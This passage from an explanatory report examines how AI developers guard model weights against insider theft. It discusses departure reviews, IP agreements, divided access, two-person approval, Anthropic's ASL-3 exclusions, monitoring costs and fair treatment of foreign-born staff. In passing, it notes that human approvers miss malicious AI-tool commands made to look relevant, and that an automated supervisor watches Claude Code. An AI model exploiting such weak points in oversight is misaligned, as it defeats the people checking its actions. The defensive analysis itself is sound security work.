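The review best suits entitled independents, who usually start stealing shortly before they leave and often make little effort to hide it. It should also catch some ambitious leaders, because many of them steal in their final month too. However, leaders often start earlier, so a competitor might already have the earlier material by the time a review finds the latest theft.

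Moore and colleagues assume that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves, so they count a review as successful if it covers his last theft. By that measure, a 60-day review of Ding would have succeeded, even though most of the documents had left Google's network months earlier.

The assumption suits model weights even less, because a sponsor can use them as soon as it receives a copy. The insider may also have no reason to resign. If he stays, he might be able to supply the next model too, and his employer never gets the resignation notice that would prompt a review. The CERT researchers recognised that employers would need a different procedure for insiders who stay.

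A developer could conduct year-round reviews of everyone with access to model weights. CERT's procedure concentrates on departing employees because CERT assumes that no organisation has the resources to examine every employee's records that closely all the time. But a developer would need to do this only for people with access to the weights, so the resources required depend partly on how many people have it.

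### Do IP agreements prevent theft?

Of the 48 thieves CERT studied, 21 (44%) had signed an IP agreement, so signing one doesn't stop everyone. CERT didn't find out how many honest employees had signed one, so the agreements may still stop many people.

Suppose 80% of all staff at these companies had signed the agreements. Since only 44% of the thieves had, people who signed would have stolen about a fifth as often as people who didn't. If only 20% of all staff had signed, people who signed would have stolen about three times as often as people who didn't. Even if we knew what share of all staff had signed, we couldn't be sure that the agreements caused the difference, because companies that use them may also take other precautions.

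CERT also links agreements to more lying, perhaps only because employers that have them ask more questions. Those questions can be useful, because an employer has good reason to investigate if an employee says he has returned everything and the records show otherwise. CERT's researchers also recommend agreements because an employee's clear, formal acceptance of the employer's ownership helps the employer defend its rights in court.

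Agreements are probably more useful against entitled independents than against ambitious leaders. An engineer who believes his code belongs to him might change his mind if his manager explains the company's position early and repeats it when he moves to a new project. Hanley and colleagues list clarifying ownership as a way to prevent the theft in a sample case, in which a man downloaded files after his employer refused him a raise and a transfer. Someone recruited by a foreign government already knows the weights aren't his, so clarifying ownership wouldn't change his plans.

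### Dividing access creates witnesses

Segregation of privilege is a more direct obstacle to a lone thief, who often has authorised access to everything he steals. If his employer divides that access, he has to take less, find a way around the restriction or ask someone for help.

Asking for help makes the theft more like the ambitious leader pattern and creates a witness. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has to approach four colleagues and each has a 20% chance of reporting him. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports him is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of people approached and their willingness to report.

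| Colleagues approached | Nobody reports, if each has a 20% chance of reporting | Nobody reports, if each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% |

A real leader who approached people he trusted would do better than the 20% column shows. The head of the public finance department who took his whole team to a competitor presumably knew who would keep quiet.

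Colleagues' decisions to report may also depend on one another. Suppose that half of all teams are so loyal that nobody would report the leader, and that in the other half each person has a 40% chance of doing so. The average is still 20%, but a leader who approached four people from one team would now go unreported 56% of the time. Dividing access between people who already work closely together therefore protects less than dividing it between separate teams.

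A company can improve these odds by making reporting safer and easier. This matters most when the leader is a senior executive, because his subordinates may fear for their jobs. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that protects staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its safety rules, and it added a way to raise questions informally. Because the policy is about those rules, it may not cover every attempted theft, but a similar channel could help someone a leader tried to recruit.

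### Approval by a second person

Know-how divides naturally between teams, but a model needs all its weights to work. Instead of dividing the weights, developers can require a second employee to approve any access to them. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. Anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason and request it for a limited time.

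This stops a researcher from getting the weights through seniority alone. But he needs only one other person, and in the example above a single colleague would stay silent 80% of the time. He may not even have to recruit anyone, because a coworker who hears a believable reason may approve the request in good faith and have nothing to report. The woman in CERT's cases who asked to join a special project got wider access in much the same way, apparently without telling her supervisor why she wanted it.

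People also pay less attention to requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its employees, when asked to approve commands from its AI programming tool, Claude Code, are poor at catching malicious ones that have been made to look relevant, even in simple ways. The company thinks this is probably because they so rarely see a malicious command. Requests for access to weights are presumably less frequent and more carefully checked, but a company that approved dozens a day could have the same problem.

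The second approver should therefore know enough about the work to judge the reason for a request, and preferably should not report to the person making it. The two could still conspire, so it would also help to log each request in a record that neither can alter.

### What AI developers say they do

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all recognise insiders and the theft of weights as threats. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes approval by more than one person in its model of a typical frontier AI company. The model is a reasonable guess at common practice, but it relies mostly on what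 companies and their staff have said publicly.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to give researchers tools that work without direct access to model weights, and to restrict information about training techniques by role. It also planned to train staff about insider risk, encourage them to report it, and place fake model weights on its systems that would trigger an alert if anyone opened them. Such a decoy could expose a thief before he used anything he had taken.

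By February 2026, Anthropic said it required a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. It also limited how fast data could leave sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Only company-managed, approved devices could connect to systems containing weights. These controls are part of ASL-3, Anthropic's name for the stronger protections it applies to its more capable models.

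Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 to protect model weights against non-state attackers, but they come with large exclusions. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

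The February 2026 report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition depends on access, not skill. The table applies it to CERT's patterns.

| Insider | Closest pattern | Does ASL-3 aim to stop him? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who can't request access to systems that process weights | either | yes |
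| Senior researcher who can, and who acts alone | entitled independent | no |
| Employee without such access, recruited by a rival company | ambitious leader | yes |
| Employee recruited by a state programme that targets Anthropic | ambitious leader | no |

Anthropic's exclusion covers the insiders most likely to be able to take its weights. The controls still apply to them, and needing a colleague's approval could deter or delay a researcher. But Anthropic doesn't claim the controls are enough to stop these insiders, and says that doing so would take more security investment than it has made so far.

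Outsiders have also questioned where the exclusion ends, since Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could have a motive to steal the weights and would succeed if they tried. A reply on Anthropic's behalf said the policy didn't cover this threat. The critic's broader point is reasonable, because requiring two Anthropic employees to approve a request gives little protection against someone who controls the machines.

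Anthropic's arrangements may have changed since February. The company put Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect in July and issued another risk report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

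Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for concerning behaviour by people and AI models. By July 2027 the company aims to complete most of a list of wider security improvements. Continuous monitoring of the records would address the main weakness of the departure review, because it doesn't depend on anyone resigning. But it would have to cover the right systems. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's existing after-the-fact monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters.

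### The cost to research and trust

Researchers work faster when they can examine a model directly and read other teams' results. Each approval takes time, and restricting access to training methods may keep a useful idea from someone who could have improved it. Anthropic has built prototypes of highly secure working environments, partly to measure how much they would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two, but by October it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

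Restricting access to weights may disrupt research less than restricting access to know-how. Many researchers can do their work through a tool that runs the model without letting them copy the weights, but they can't easily use a training method without learning how it works. A company could reasonably put the strictest limits on weights and rely more on agreements, departure reviews and good management to protect know-how.

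Monitoring can also produce far more warnings than people can investigate. In February 2026, Anthropic's automated supervisor for Claude Code flagged about 10,000 actions a week. Other AI systems filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor looks for harmful actions by the AI, not by employees, but a system that monitored employees could easily have the same problem.

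Because theft is rare, false accusations are likely. Suppose 200 people leave a company in a year and two of them have taken files. If a review flags 70% of thieves and 5% of honest people, it will flag one or two thieves and about ten people who did nothing wrong. Moore and colleagues cited the risk of false accusations as one reason their procedure is difficult to test in real organisations. Reviewers should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of theft.

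Employees who feel their company distrusts them may also become less loyal. In CERT's models, weaker loyalty contributes to theft, so intrusive monitoring could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Hanley and colleagues advise employers to consult legal, personnel and privacy staff before monitoring employees, and caution that monitoring offers no guarantees. Telling employees what the company records and who can read it would also help.

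### Fair treatment of foreign-born staff

Many AI researchers work outside their country of birth, and they could easily bear more than their share of suspicion. Colleagues who have heard that foreign governments recruit insiders may report an engineer's trip to see his parents in Beijing but not another engineer's holiday in Spain. A company that encourages reporting therefore has to explain which conduct to report, such as an undeclared job with a competitor or a request for access that doesn't fit the person's work.

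CERT has no evidence that theft rates differ by birthplace. Even if they did, screening by birthplace would be unfair to many people. If two in every 1,000 people from one country stole, compared with one in 1,000 from elsewhere, 998 of every 1,000 people from that country would still be honest.

Gekker and colleagues propose vetting people who need access to sensitive AI capabilities. If the scheme closely followed US security clearances, which normally require citizenship, it would shut out many researchers who have done nothing wrong. It could also push some of them to join foreign competitors and take with them the know-how the scheme was meant to protect.

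Moore and colleagues say that employers must treat insiders consistently and fairly whatever level of review they choose. The simplest way to do this is to base the checks on access. If everyone who can reach the weights needs a second person's approval and goes through the same review, foreign-born researchers face no more scrutiny than their colleagues. A company that checked only its foreign-born staff would also miss thieves like the two US-born insiders in CERT's 2013 study of thefts for foreign beneficiaries.
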